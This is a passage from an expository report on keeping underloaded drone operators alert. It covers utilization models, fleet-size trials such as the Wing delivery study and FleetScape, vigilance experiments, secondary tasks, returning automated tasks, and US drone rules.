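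The release policy doesn't help an underloaded operator. At 10 percent busy she is nearly always below the threshold, so the software hands over each task immediately and she spends about 75 seconds on it. Holding tasks back can prevent overload, but it can't give her more work. The left side of the curve implies that filler tasks would speed her up, but only because the equation sets b to 1 for any task, useful or not. A designer would need to test whether filler has this effect on people.

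Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, distinguish models like this, in which operators take as long as they like over each task, from models in which the software tells them how long to spend. They develop a model of the latter kind for an operator who examines evidence from a surveillance drone and decides whether something is wrong in a region. The evidence accumulates gradually and contains random noise, so accuracy improves with time. If both answers are equally likely and the operator has no bias, the probability of a correct decision after t seconds is

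P(correct) = Φ(k√t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how clear the evidence is compared with the noise. Taking k = 0.3 as an illustration, she is right 88 percent of the time after 15 seconds, 95 percent after 30 seconds and 99 percent after 60 seconds. While she looks, the other tasks in the queue lose value. The software weighs the accuracy she would gain from a longer look against the cost of this delay, so it recommends shorter looks when the queue is long.

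This basic version leaves out fatigue and boredom and has no best level of utilization. Srivastava and colleagues treat control of utilization as a further research question and cite other work on it. But their model shows how added work could do harm even when the average load is low. If an operator cuts a 30-second look to 15 seconds because a synthetic target is waiting, her chance of a wrong decision rises from 5 percent to 12 percent, with k = 0.3.

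### Turning a target into vehicles or tasks

Once a designer has a target utilization, it is easy to calculate how to reach it. If each vehicle needs a 15-second task every 10 minutes, it takes 90 seconds of the operator's time an hour, which adds 2.5 percent utilization. The designer can add vehicles until utilization reaches the target, or keep four vehicles and make up the difference with extra 15-second tasks.

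| Target utilization | Vehicles needed | Extra tasks an hour with only four vehicles | Average wait before the operator starts a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| 30% | 12 | 48 | 6 seconds |
| 40% | 16 | 72 | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 28 | 144 | 35 seconds |

The waits come from the simple queue formula, which treats every task alike. Real tasks would have shorter waits if the software set the extra ones aside whenever a vehicle needed help.

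Raising workload from 10 to 30 percent without more vehicles means adding 48 tasks to the 24 real ones. The operator then gets a task every 50 seconds on average, and two out of three exist only to keep her busy. Reaching the 40 percent that Saephan and Sadler cite as a lower limit would take 72 extra tasks, or three out of every four. Operators seem unlikely to take those tasks seriously for long, though this would depend on the tasks.

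If operators speed up as they get busier, the designer would need even more tasks. On Savla and Frazzoli's curve, an operator at 10 percent utilization completes about five standard tasks an hour, and one at 30 percent completes about 27. Tripling utilization would therefore take between five and six times as many tasks.

Adding vehicles gives the operator real work instead of filler tasks, but all the vehicles may need help at the same time. If bad weather affects every vehicle at once and each needs a 15-second task, the last of four vehicles waits 45 seconds. The last of 12 waits almost three minutes, and the last of 28 waits almost seven. Software can stop issuing filler tasks during a storm, but the operator still has to manage the extra vehicles already in the air.

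The vehicle counts in the table are probably too high as well, since they are calculated as if the operator notices every problem immediately. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in their model, the predicted number of drones one person could control dropped by up to 67 percent, which would reduce 28 vehicles to nine. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting.

### Different people, jobs and shifts

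A fleet size that gives one operator 70 percent utilization can overwhelm a slower colleague. A fleet of 28 vehicles generates 168 tasks an hour. An operator who takes 20 seconds per task instead of 15 is busy 93 percent of the time, and the average wait rises from 35 seconds to almost five minutes. Hart's operators also differed widely when they had little to do, so a minimum load that suits one operator may not suit another.

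The best utilization target also depends on how much of the job is watching. Raising utilization from 10 to 30 percent takes 12 minutes of every hour away from an operator's search of infrared video. The same increase might do no harm if the operator only has to respond to alarms.

Most of the evidence comes from sessions much shorter than a working shift. Lee and colleagues' trials lasted up to 20 minutes, and the fast missions on the MIT simulator lasted ten. Savla and Frazzoli's equation can't predict the effects of a full shift either. With τ at 300 seconds, 95 percent of the operator's starting state has faded after 15 minutes, so the model makes the same prediction for someone in the first hour of a shift as for someone in the eighth if their last few tasks were the same. A load that suits people for 20 minutes may become exhausting or unbearably dull over eight hours.

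Any limit also needs a time window. Lee and colleagues point out that 70 percent over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and a 6-minute break, or two rounds of 7 minutes of work and a 3-minute break. They found no sign that the effects of one heavy stretch carried over to the next, but their longest break was 30 seconds. In a quiet job, the gaps between tasks are likely to matter more than the average workload.

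A designer who needs numbers now can calculate the upper limit from the longest wait acceptable in the mission, using the task times of the slowest qualified operator. The lower limit has to come from a trial. The designer could raise required utilization to 10, 15 and then 20 percent over full shifts, and stop when an increase no longer reduces the number of events operators miss. If they miss as many at 20 percent as they did before the trial, low workload probably wasn't causing the misses.

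## Adding vehicles

One obvious way to give an idle operator real work is to have her supervise more drones. Companies also want larger fleets because they save money. If one pilot supervises 80 delivery drones instead of 20, each delivery costs a quarter as much in pilot wages. The company saves that money whether or not the pilot is more alert, and it saves more with every extra drone, so it has no reason to stop at the fleet size that keeps her most attentive. A company that presents a larger fleet as a cure for boredom should be able to show that its pilots miss less when they supervise more drones.

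### How much work another drone brings

The number of drones matters less than how often each one needs help. If each of N drones needs s seconds of the operator's time every T seconds, her utilization is

U = F + N × s / T

where F is the share of her time that goes on the fleet as a whole, such as checking the weather.

Assuming for now that F is zero, four drones that each need 15 seconds of help every two hours take up 30 seconds of the operator's time per hour. Reaching 10 percent utilization would take 48 drones, and reaching 40 percent would take 192. If engineers halve how often each drone needs help, the fleet has to double to keep the operator as busy.

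With 48 drones she would get a request every two and a half minutes on average, compared with one every half-hour with four. That would break up the quiet periods if the drones needed help at unrelated times, but drones in the same fleet fly through the same weather, rely on the same satellite navigation and usually run the same software. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite operating experience with digital control systems in the nuclear industry, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a software fault common to every identical copy. A fleet of identical drones has the same weakness, and a fault that made all 48 need help together would give her 12 minutes of work at once.

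Suppose every request came from a shared fault that struck once every two hours. The operator would still be busy 10 percent of the time, but she would have nothing to do for 108 minutes and then work continuously for 12. Going from four drones to 48 would lengthen the emergency from one minute to 12 and shorten the idle period from 119 minutes to 108.

Before enlarging a fleet, a designer should count the interventions in the logs that concerned a single drone, because only those will fill the operator's quiet time. Shared faults require a command that acts on every drone, such as a button that stops all launches. Such a command makes a large fleet safer, but it also means that extra drones add hardly any work.

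### Six pilots and up to 96 delivery drones

Adams and colleagues tested a fleet of this kind in their trial with Wing. The drones and their deliveries were simulated, but the pilots were Wing employees using the company's own interface at one of its training facilities. They supervised an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. The drones took delivery orders and flew them without help. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could pause operations, which stopped further launches. In real operations they can also order drones to land at once, but this option was not available in the trial.

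Each 60-minute session had six ten-minute blocks, always in the same order. Quiet blocks alternated with blocks that had one approaching crewed aircraft, then two crewed aircraft, and finally bad weather. The pilot had to watch the crewed aircraft but did not need to pause operations for them. The bad weather required the pilot to stop operations for the rest of the session.

Seven pilots took part, but Adams and colleagues dropped one whose simulator had the wrong settings. In the first session, three of the remaining six had 10 launch sites and three had 24, and all six had a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air. All six then flew a second session the same day with 24 sites and a target of 80 to 100 drones.

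| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by the computer model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Workload estimated from body sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload ratings, rescaled | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers to situation-awareness questions | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

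The busiest condition averaged 90 drones in the first week and 62 in the second, and Adams and colleagues could not find out why. Even so, every pilot had at least twice as many drones in the second session as in the first.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between conditions. When the number of drones rose 2.6-fold, the sensor-based workload estimate rose by about 1 percent and stayed well below the overload threshold of 60.

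Before the trial, Adams and colleagues had predicted the workload with the formula

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload of monitoring one drone and n is the number of drones. The logarithm means that each doubling of the fleet adds the same amount of work, on the reasoning that people scan a crowded display efficiently. They based the 0.5 partly on Julie Adams's earlier work with OFFSET, a US military research programme on robot swarms. One OFFSET team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) lists 183 in its final fleet, 44 of them on the ground. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another team describes a field experiment on whether one person could command more than 150.

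The formula implies an 18 percent rise in workload between the smaller and larger delivery fleets. The full model, which also included the unexpected events and the researchers' questions, predicted overload in every condition. Measured workload was about a third of the prediction, a gap Adams and colleagues blame on the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of job.

A simpler explanation for the flat workload is that nearly all of the pilots' work was part of F, the work that doesn't depend on fleet size. They had the same airspace to watch and the same pause button whether 30 or 90 drones were flying. A single crewed aircraft raised their workload slightly, by the same amount with either fleet. With two crewed aircraft, the larger fleet raised workload very slightly towards the end of the block.

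Pilots also used the interface less with more drones, averaging 206 actions a session instead of 263. They appeared to use it more with extra launch sites, since the three pilots with 24 sites made 1,031 actions in total and the three with 10 sites made 544. But individual habits could easily account for that difference, because one pilot made 548 actions in a single session, more than the whole 10-site group.

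These results are encouraging for a company that wants each pilot to supervise more drones, but they suggest that adding drones of this kind won't help give a bored pilot something to do.

### How far to trust the Wing results

The trial is better evidence about capacity than about boredom, because the pilots were seldom idle. In every ten-minute block, the researchers asked them to rate their workload twice and answer three questions about the situation, which added 30 interruptions an hour to the scripted events. The average sensor-based score was also well above 20, the cut-off for underload, so extra drones had little underload to relieve.

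The pilots' own ratings look more like underload, but the scale exaggerates this. Pilots rated seven components of workload from 1 to 7, and Adams and colleagues expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum, 49, so the lowest possible score was 14, not zero. The busiest condition scored 18.4, which is an average rating of 1.3. The pilots clearly found the work light, but the cut-off of 20 means little on this scale.

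An hour is also short compared with a working shift. For pilots with 24 sites and fewer drones, estimated workload fell from 34.2 in the first quiet block to 24.5 in the third, and it might have kept falling in a longer session. With more drones it fell only from 30.7 to 27.7, which could mean that the larger fleet kept pilots busier for longer. But the larger fleet always came second, when pilots already knew what to expect, which would explain the lower starting point. Practice may also have hidden some extra work that the larger fleet caused.

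Wing also had a stake in the outcome. It provided the pilots, the simulator, the building and the staff who triggered the crewed-aircraft encounters. An award from the University Space Research Association supported the work. Adams and colleagues present the research as a way of informing regulators, and they expected that the number of drones would make no difference. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and it would be hard to recruit working delivery pilots without a delivery company. But Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that they "debunk" the theory that more drones harm performance, because they tested six pilots with one company's drones, none of which needed individual help.

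Phase II was supposed to vary factors more likely to cause trouble, such as the size of the area and how its geography differs from place to place. Its results do not seem to be public yet.

### The weather update most pilots missed

The situation-awareness scores of 93 to 96 percent are limited evidence of awareness, because the questions were easy. For one question, pilots had to name the crewed aircraft behaving most erratically, and in quiet blocks any aircraft on the display counted as correct. For the other two, they had to say whether they expected the system's status or operability to change soon, and the right answer was nearly always "no". A pilot who identified the approaching aircraft, answered "no" every time and never noticed the bad weather would have scored 89 percent.

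This nearly happened in the first session. About two minutes after a new weather report appeared, four of the six pilots answered the next question wrong because they had not noticed the report or had not acted on it. Three were still answering wrong more than five minutes after the report appeared.

The test was somewhat unfair because the weather report was a line of text on a slide, not one of the pilots' usual tools, and the researchers had not told the first two pilots when to expect an update. Pilots did better in the second session, which Adams and colleagues attribute to learning. Still, this was the only event that required pilots to stop the fleet. Adding drones would not have made the report easier to notice, and it would have put more aircraft in bad weather while the pilot overlooked the report.

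### Drones that need individual help

Fleet size matters much more when each drone brings its own problems. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The pilots wore mixed-reality headsets that showed the site as a miniature model. They relaunched drones after charging, sent them to other buildings and sometimes flew them by hand, for example when a drone lost its GPS position. GPS faults increased in proportion to the number of drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on.

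| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Most of the loss of awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, while output per drone barely changed. A company that looked only at output would have concluded that ten drones were fine. The later fall in output per drone was partly unavoidable. The site had 532 inspection points, so if each counts only once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 points each.

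With five drones, pilots took manual control more often, and some tried to improve the order in which the drones inspected the buildings. With 15, they left more to the automation and mostly responded to alerts. One pilot said that with a large fleet he no longer had the resources to improve the plan and just tried to keep every drone safe. Adding drones can therefore make an operator busier but less informed about each one, which is a poor outcome if the aim was to keep her engaged.

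The figures are rough because there were only six pilots, with large differences between them. Even the smallest fleet gave them a moderate workload, so the experiment tested adding drones only for pilots who were already busy and can't show whether bored pilots would benefit.

Extra vehicles might distract an operator. In a smaller comparison, Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, got complete eye-tracking data from only two people, who searched surveillance images for targets during ten-minute missions. A beginner with four vehicles kept 90 percent of his gaze on the image window while searching, and an expert user with eight kept 78 percent. Peters and colleagues suggest that the expert may have felt pressure to check on his other vehicles, but the gap may instead be due to the difference in experience.

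### More to watch, but no more to do

Drones that never need help still give the operator more to look at. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) laboratory studied how having more aircraft to watch affects attention. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) had 48 male students watch a simulated air traffic control display for two hours. Each student saw 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. About every three minutes, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999, which stood for a malfunction, and the student had to press a button. These signals were equally frequent in all three groups, so students with 16 aircraft had four times as many to watch as those with four, but the same number of signals to respond to.

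The students missed only one of the 1,920 signals, but those with more aircraft took longer to respond. The average response took 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16. Only the students with 16 aircraft slowed down over the two hours, mainly because their slowest responses went from an average of 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last. Their fastest responses did not change significantly. Thackray and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that attention lapsed increasingly often.

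All three groups reported more boredom and less attentiveness by the end, with no significant difference between them, so the extra aircraft did not make the job more interesting. The response times also fit poorly with the logarithm in the Wing model. If each doubling of the fleet had the same effect, going from 8 aircraft to 16 would have added about as much time as going from 4 to 8, but it added more than three times as much. Response time isn't the same as workload, but this is a reason to be careful about extending the formula to very large fleets.

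A study by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein (1966), discussed by Thackray and colleagues, suggests why a crowded display might be a problem. With 32 symbols and 36 signals an hour, average response times rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of signals, the slowdown disappeared. One explanation is that people keep looking as long as they find something often enough. If so, adding a drone that occasionally needs help could support the operator's attention, but adding one that never does would make the operator less likely to find something with each look at the display.

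Jack Adams's experiments on complex displays suggest the opposite. In a 1961 experiment with 12 signals an hour, responses slowed by only about one second over three hours, whether people watched 6 symbols or 36. Thackray and colleagues could not explain the conflicting results. In all three experiments, however, people took longer to respond when they had more to watch.

These were radar-like displays with simple signals, and a 20-second delay would be harmless in many drone missions. A more serious limitation is that none of the experiments, old or new, gave more drones to operators who were already bored. A designer who wants to try this should add a few drones at a time, choose a mission in which each drone will occasionally need individual help, and check whether operators notice problems sooner, including problems that affect the whole fleet.

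### How many drones one person may fly in the United States

US law limits such trials. The rule for small drones, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 107.35*, prohibits anyone from flying or acting as the responsible pilot for more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft* quotes FAA guidance that the rule applies even when the aircraft are automated.

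The FAA can waive this limit. Its sample application, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application*, covers four drones. The lawyer who runs that site says he has obtained waivers for light shows and crop spraying. Companies that deliver packages can also apply for certification under Part 135, a separate set of rules. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports seven certified drone operators.

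A new rule, Part 108, would let qualified companies fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without case-by-case waivers, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Under the 2025 proposal, "flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary, and the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says they would not need a pilot's certificate. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reported five days later that its contents were not yet public. The FAA has until 7 December to issue the rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

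Until the new rule takes effect, a designer who wants to add drones to keep a pilot alert must first get permission for the larger fleet. A company approved to fly four drones can't give a drowsy pilot a fifth mid-shift.

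## Adding secondary tasks or returning automated ones

A designer who can't enlarge the fleet can give the operator other work. This can be unrelated to the mission, like a quiz or a chat with a colleague, or useful side work, like writing reports or reviewing images. The designer can also return an automated part of the mission to the operator, such as identifying targets. All of these raise utilization, but they differ in which senses they draw away from the drones, and some are much easier to drop when a drone needs help.

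| Added work | What it competes with | Does it keep the operator's picture of the mission current? | Can the operator drop it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken quiz or word game | Listening and speaking, including radio calls | No | Yes, if the software stops asking |
| Conversation | Listening and speaking | Only if it is about the mission | Usually |
| Writing reports | Eyes, hands and memory | Only if the report is about the current mission | Not without losing her place |
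| Reviewing images | Eyes, and the same kind of searching as live video | Only if the images are recent | Yes, between images |
| A returned mission task | Usually eyes and hands | Yes, for the part she handles | Only if the automation can take over midway |

### Talking to a tired driver

Most of the favourable evidence comes from driving simulators. Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding* cites a 2009 experiment by Gershon and colleagues in which drivers answered multiple-choice general-knowledge questions on a long, dull drive. The quiz made them hold their lane more steadily. In a 2011 experiment, Atchley and Chan had drivers play a word game during a drive of about 25 minutes. The game helped drivers who played only near the end, but not those who played throughout.

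In the 90-minute follow-up, reported in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, Atchley, Chan and Gregersen had students drive on a straight, nearly empty simulated highway. In the word game, drivers heard a word and replied with the first word that came to mind, and a new word followed after four seconds. One group played only in the last of nine blocks, each about ten minutes long. Another played throughout the first block and, according to the description of the method, for two minutes in each later one. A third group listened to a radio show, and a fourth only drove.

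Drivers steered much more steadily once they started the late game. The standard deviation of their lane position fell from 0.51 metres to 0.38. In the same block it was 0.46 metres for the radio listeners, 0.49 for those who had played from the start and 0.55 for those with nothing to do. Brain recordings also showed the late players becoming more alert. No other group changed significantly between the last two blocks.

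The drivers also passed billboards for fast-food restaurants, which nobody had asked them to remember. Those who had played from the start later recalled 34 percent of the billboards, while the late players and the drivers with no task each recalled 64 percent. Talking had kept the early players fairly steady in their lane at the beginning, but they took in less of their surroundings. Drone supervisors don't steer, so the billboard result is more relevant to them than the lane-keeping result.

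Atchley and colleagues dropped 29 of the 69 volunteers because of equipment failures and excessive movement, which left only ten drivers per group. The late game also ran until the end of the drive, so we don't know whether its effect would have lasted after the game stopped. Drivers also had to brake for sudden stop signs. This would have been a better test of readiness for an emergency, but the results section includes no braking times.

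Atchley and colleagues cite an experiment in which a word game slowed people's responses on a visual tracking task more than a conversation did, perhaps because people can let a conversation lapse when something else needs attention. But they also cite research linking phone calls while driving to a fourfold increase in crash risk, even with a hands-free phone. Talking to a colleague in the control room, who can see that a drone is in trouble and stop talking, is probably safer than talking to someone on the phone.

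### Questions that help people spot hazards

Mishler and Chen tested detection by having 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive and respond whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. One group occasionally got general-knowledge questions, another got questions about the road that they had to look around to answer, and the rest got none.

Overall, people detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on. Their response criterion shifted, but their sensitivity also fell, so they were not just becoming more reluctant to respond. The decline was smaller for people who got general-knowledge questions than for the other two groups.

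Neither of the usual theories, boredom or exhausted attention, fully explains this result. If boredom were the only cause, questions about the road should have helped most, since they were more engaging. If exhausted attention were the only cause, both kinds of question should have made things worse. Mishler and Chen conclude that both causes contribute.

One plausible explanation is that the road questions drew people's eyes away from the oncoming cars, while the general-knowledge questions left their eyes free and gave them a short rest from watching. *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* makes the related argument that people lose track of the goal of watching if they pursue it without interruption, and that briefly switching to another task prevents this.

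Asking drone operators about a drone's battery makes them check it, but also takes their eyes off the video, which is a problem if the next fault is likely to appear there. Trivia questions won't update their picture of the mission, but may interfere less with their search of the video.

### Tests on surveillance video

The experiments closest to drone work are less encouraging. *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) tested 16 staff at a US air base, who watched simulated video from two fixed cameras over city intersections. In 45 minutes they had to spot about 18 instances of suspicious behaviour, each typically visible for 11 seconds among ordinary street life. Everyone did one session with no added task and one with either alarms or a mental task, on a random schedule.

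The added tasks had no significant effect on hits or false alarms. Participants did not find the sessions more engaging, and they rated their workload at about 32 out of 100 with the added tasks and 34 without. But sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. For someone who normally misses four of the 18 targets, cutting misses by 30 percent would mean detecting only about one more per session.

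In 2007, St. John and Risser ran the experiment that French and colleagues later followed up. Their participants looked for a slightly oversized truck icon among ordinary ones, with a new icon every two seconds. Each time a participant missed a target, the software played a ringtone or read out three or four digits to put in order. All of these interventions cut misses by about 30 percent, but the digit tasks also made people miss targets that were on the screen at the same time.

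French and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. St. John and Risser gave people tasks just after a lapse of attention, while French and colleagues gave them at random times. But when a task follows every miss, people can also learn from it that they have missed something, if they work out the pattern. A plain ringtone worked as well as the harder digit tasks, as we would expect if the benefit came from feedback. Software can't give this feedback on a live mission, because if it could detect the missed target, it could simply point it out.

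St. John and Risser later used sensors that tracked eyes, head movements and brain activity, instead of misses, to trigger the added task. Eighteen people missed 17 percent fewer targets when the sensors triggered the task than when it came at random. Everyone got added tasks, though, so the difference could mean either that well-timed tasks helped or that badly timed ones hurt.

Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, added the missing comparison with no task. They found that giving people a mental task on a schedule resembling the one the sensors had produced made no difference. This makes it less likely that harm from badly timed tasks explains the 17 percent, although the two experiments used different displays. Carretta and French doubt that the method is robust in realistic work, especially without sensors.

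Designers who want to use quizzes to improve detection will probably need a way to measure inattention. Eye tracking is the obvious candidate for drone operators. It is better to quiz an operator because she hasn't looked at the map for three minutes than because ten minutes have passed.

### Two or three tasks at once

Continuous tasks have a worse record than short questions, which leave the operator free to watch in between. Mishler and Chen cite experiments by Helton and Russell in which people watched for a rare letter O among similar letters while doing a second task. Detection declined more steeply among those who had to hold more in memory. Mishler and Chen note that the helpful tasks in the successful driving experiments, by contrast, were mostly infrequent and did not overlap with the watching.

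Some psychologists had hoped that two tasks would be about the right number. Luna and colleagues found that detection declined much less when people had two tasks than when they had one or three. Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, tried to repeat this result in a larger experiment on brain stimulation.

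Everyone saw the same sequence of displays, and only the instructions differed. People with one task watched for an arrow that was clearly out of line. People with two tasks also stopped a countdown whenever one appeared. A third group, whose data came from earlier studies, did both tasks and also reported which way the arrow pointed. This time detection declined with two tasks as well as with one, and it declined most with three. Half the participants received weak electrical stimulation of the brain, which reduced the decline only in people with three tasks.

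In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 participants respond to targets while following a moving object in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. The targets came sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. Different measures of performance began to decline at different times, especially when targets came quickly. Rann and Almor see evidence for overload, underload and people weighing up which task is worth their effort.

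The experiment can't show whether adding the second task helped, because everyone practised target detection alone before doing both tasks together. Twelve minutes is also too short to learn much about boredom. But one measure can stay steady while another gets worse. Even if an operator answers every quiz question promptly, a designer can tell little from that about how she is watching the drones.

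### Reports and image review

A secondary task that someone needs done is easier to justify than a quiz, and operators may take it more seriously. Some evidence supports using brief spoken reports. In a 1985 simulator experiment by Drory, truck drivers on a seven-hour drive performed better if they periodically read out the odometer, which Mishler and Chen describe as a short voice task every 15 minutes. A drone operator could similarly report the fleet's status over the radio. Each report would take a few seconds and require her to look at the right display, and she wouldn't have to remember anything between reports.

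Longer secondary tasks are riskier. When researchers observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring, other tasks often interrupted them, and the pilots then missed items. Pilots who weren't interrupted let their minds wander, mostly when it was unlikely to matter, but some of these lapses also led to misses.

In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), drivers took part in a virtual meeting while the car drove itself. How much they looked at the meeting was the main physiological predictor of how they responded when they had to take over. A meeting requires looking, listening and speaking at once, so it is an unusually bad secondary task. Writing a report is quieter but still takes the operator's eyes off the drones.

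If she must use her eyes for side work, short pieces are safer than long ones. Suppose she does n pieces an hour, each lasting a seconds, and never looks up until she finishes a piece. If a target is visible for v seconds, and v is shorter than a, the chance that she is busy for the whole time it is visible is

P = n × (a − v) / 3,600

An operator who spends three minutes an hour reviewing images could miss a target that is visible for 11 seconds, as in French and colleagues' videos. The chance that the review makes her miss the target entirely is 1.3 percent if she looks at twelve images separately for 15 seconds each, and 4.7 percent if she does the whole review in one go. For a problem that stays on the screen until she deals with it, splitting the review cuts the longest delay from three minutes to 15 seconds.

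The calculation leaves out the time the operator needs to refocus after each switch, which favours fewer, longer pieces of side work. It also assumes that she stops after 15 seconds. She may well carry on if the images are interesting, especially if her employer counts how many she completes. Side work should have no quota or deadline within the shift, because either would give her a reason to finish it when she should be looking at the drones.

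The homework and email that distracted Hart's participants from their drones were also useful work. None of the experiments above tested whether reviewing images or writing reports makes an underloaded drone operator better at her main job. A company might still want the reports written for productivity, but it should not count that as a safety benefit.

### Small jobs within the monitoring task

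A designer can ask operators to do slightly more with the events they already have to watch, instead of adding an unrelated task. In an air traffic control experiment by Pop, Stearman, Kazi and Durso (2012), students watched for failures in the automation that kept aircraft apart. Some also had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. Mishler and Chen report that the clicking removed the vigilance decrement.

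Sixteen students trained for six weeks and then monitored traffic for another four. The decrement disappeared only after extended practice in the more engaged condition, so a one-afternoon trial would have missed the benefit. Clicking also drew the students' attention to every new aircraft, whereas the road questions in Mishler and Chen's experiment could draw attention away from the hazard.

An older series of experiments suggests that adding decisions helps more than adding stimulation. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Jack Adams, 1963) describes three-hour sessions in which people watched aircraft symbols on a simulated air-defence display. Occasionally, the letter G beside a symbol changed to an F. Half of the 24 participants only reported which aircraft had changed. The others also had to say whether the aircraft was in the upper or lower half of the display and whether its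 number was odd or even.

People who only reported a change got slower over three hours, but those who also made a decision did not. Adams's 1961 experiment with 6 or 36 symbols gave the same result. The decision can't have worked by keeping people busy, because with one signal every five minutes they made only 12 decisions an hour, or a minute of work at five seconds each.

Other kinds of added stimulation did not prevent the slowing. It still occurred when signals were five times as frequent, and when the displays were spread out so that people had to move their heads. In one experiment, Adams had people remember the last number shown on each of four displays, and they slowed down as much as people with nothing to remember.

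These results are about speed, because people detected at least 96 percent of the signals in every condition of the first experiment. Responses that didn't slow weren't necessarily fast; for example, people in that experiment who made decisions about rare signals tended to take longest overall. If a drone problem needs a response within seconds, the operator should acknowledge it before making any extra decision.

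Adding mental load can also make monitoring worse. *Vigilance in a dynamic environment* (2016), by Stearman and Durso, reports four experiments on detecting failures of air traffic control automation. When they pooled the results, complex instructions relevant to the task produced a reliable decline in performance over time, but other kinds of mental load did not.

Adams's participants made an easy decision once a signal had caught their attention. Complex instructions, by contrast, probably burden people the whole time they are watching, because they have to remember the rules to recognise a failure. This suggests asking a drone operator "Is this vehicle civilian or military?" after the software has found a vehicle. Watching for any vehicle that breaks one of six rules would be a different and harder task.

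### Handing a task back for ten minutes

The system can also return a whole task to the operator for a while. The classic test is a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. Over three half-hour sessions, participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine instruments. They had to notice when that system failed to deal with a fault.

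Some participants had to manage the engine instruments themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after about 40 minutes with the automation, before the automation resumed. Everyone in one group got the task at that fixed time, while in another group only those who had been monitoring poorly got it. The comparison groups kept the automation throughout.

All the groups were bad at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that were then given ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures afterward, and the improvement persisted in the remaining sessions. Those sessions covered about another 40 minutes, so the experiment can't show how often an operator on an eight-hour shift would need to return to manual control.

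This doesn't show that manual work cures underload, because the participants also had two other tasks to do by hand. They may have been relying on the automation because they were busy. Doing the task themselves could have reminded them what a fault looks like, or that it was worth checking for one. An operator who has been reading her phone for an hour has too little to do, and ten minutes of manual work might help her only while it lasts.

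The improvement was also in monitoring the same task people had just done by hand. If a drone operator spends ten minutes identifying targets, we might expect her to get better at catching the classifier's mistakes, but there is no reason to assume she will also notice a change in the weather sooner. A designer should return the task whose failures operators are missing, rather than whichever is easiest to return.

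Planning is a poor task to return to operators, because Hart's busier operators already seemed to interfere with the automated planner. Identifying targets or choosing which one to inspect next is a better option if people do it about as well as the software. The software can still do the task in the background and compare its answers with the operator's, so that an operator's mistake doesn't go straight to the drones.

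It can be more honest to justify returning an automated task as training than as a way to keep operators engaged. An operator who may have to fly a drone by hand after a GPS failure needs some practice, and a quiet hour is a good time to get it. That practice can justify returning the task even if it does nothing for vigilance, as long as another operator or the automation is watching the rest of the fleet.

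### Letting software decide when to add work

Quiet periods come at irregular times, so some researchers have designed software that moves tasks between the operator and the automation as her workload changes. Jamison Heard, Julian Fortune and Julie Adams developed one such system, SAHRTA, for people who supervise robots. It uses sensors to estimate several components of workload, much as in the Wing delivery trial, which Adams also led. It then predicts the operator's performance and uses the workload estimates and this prediction to choose a level of automation or a way of interacting with her.

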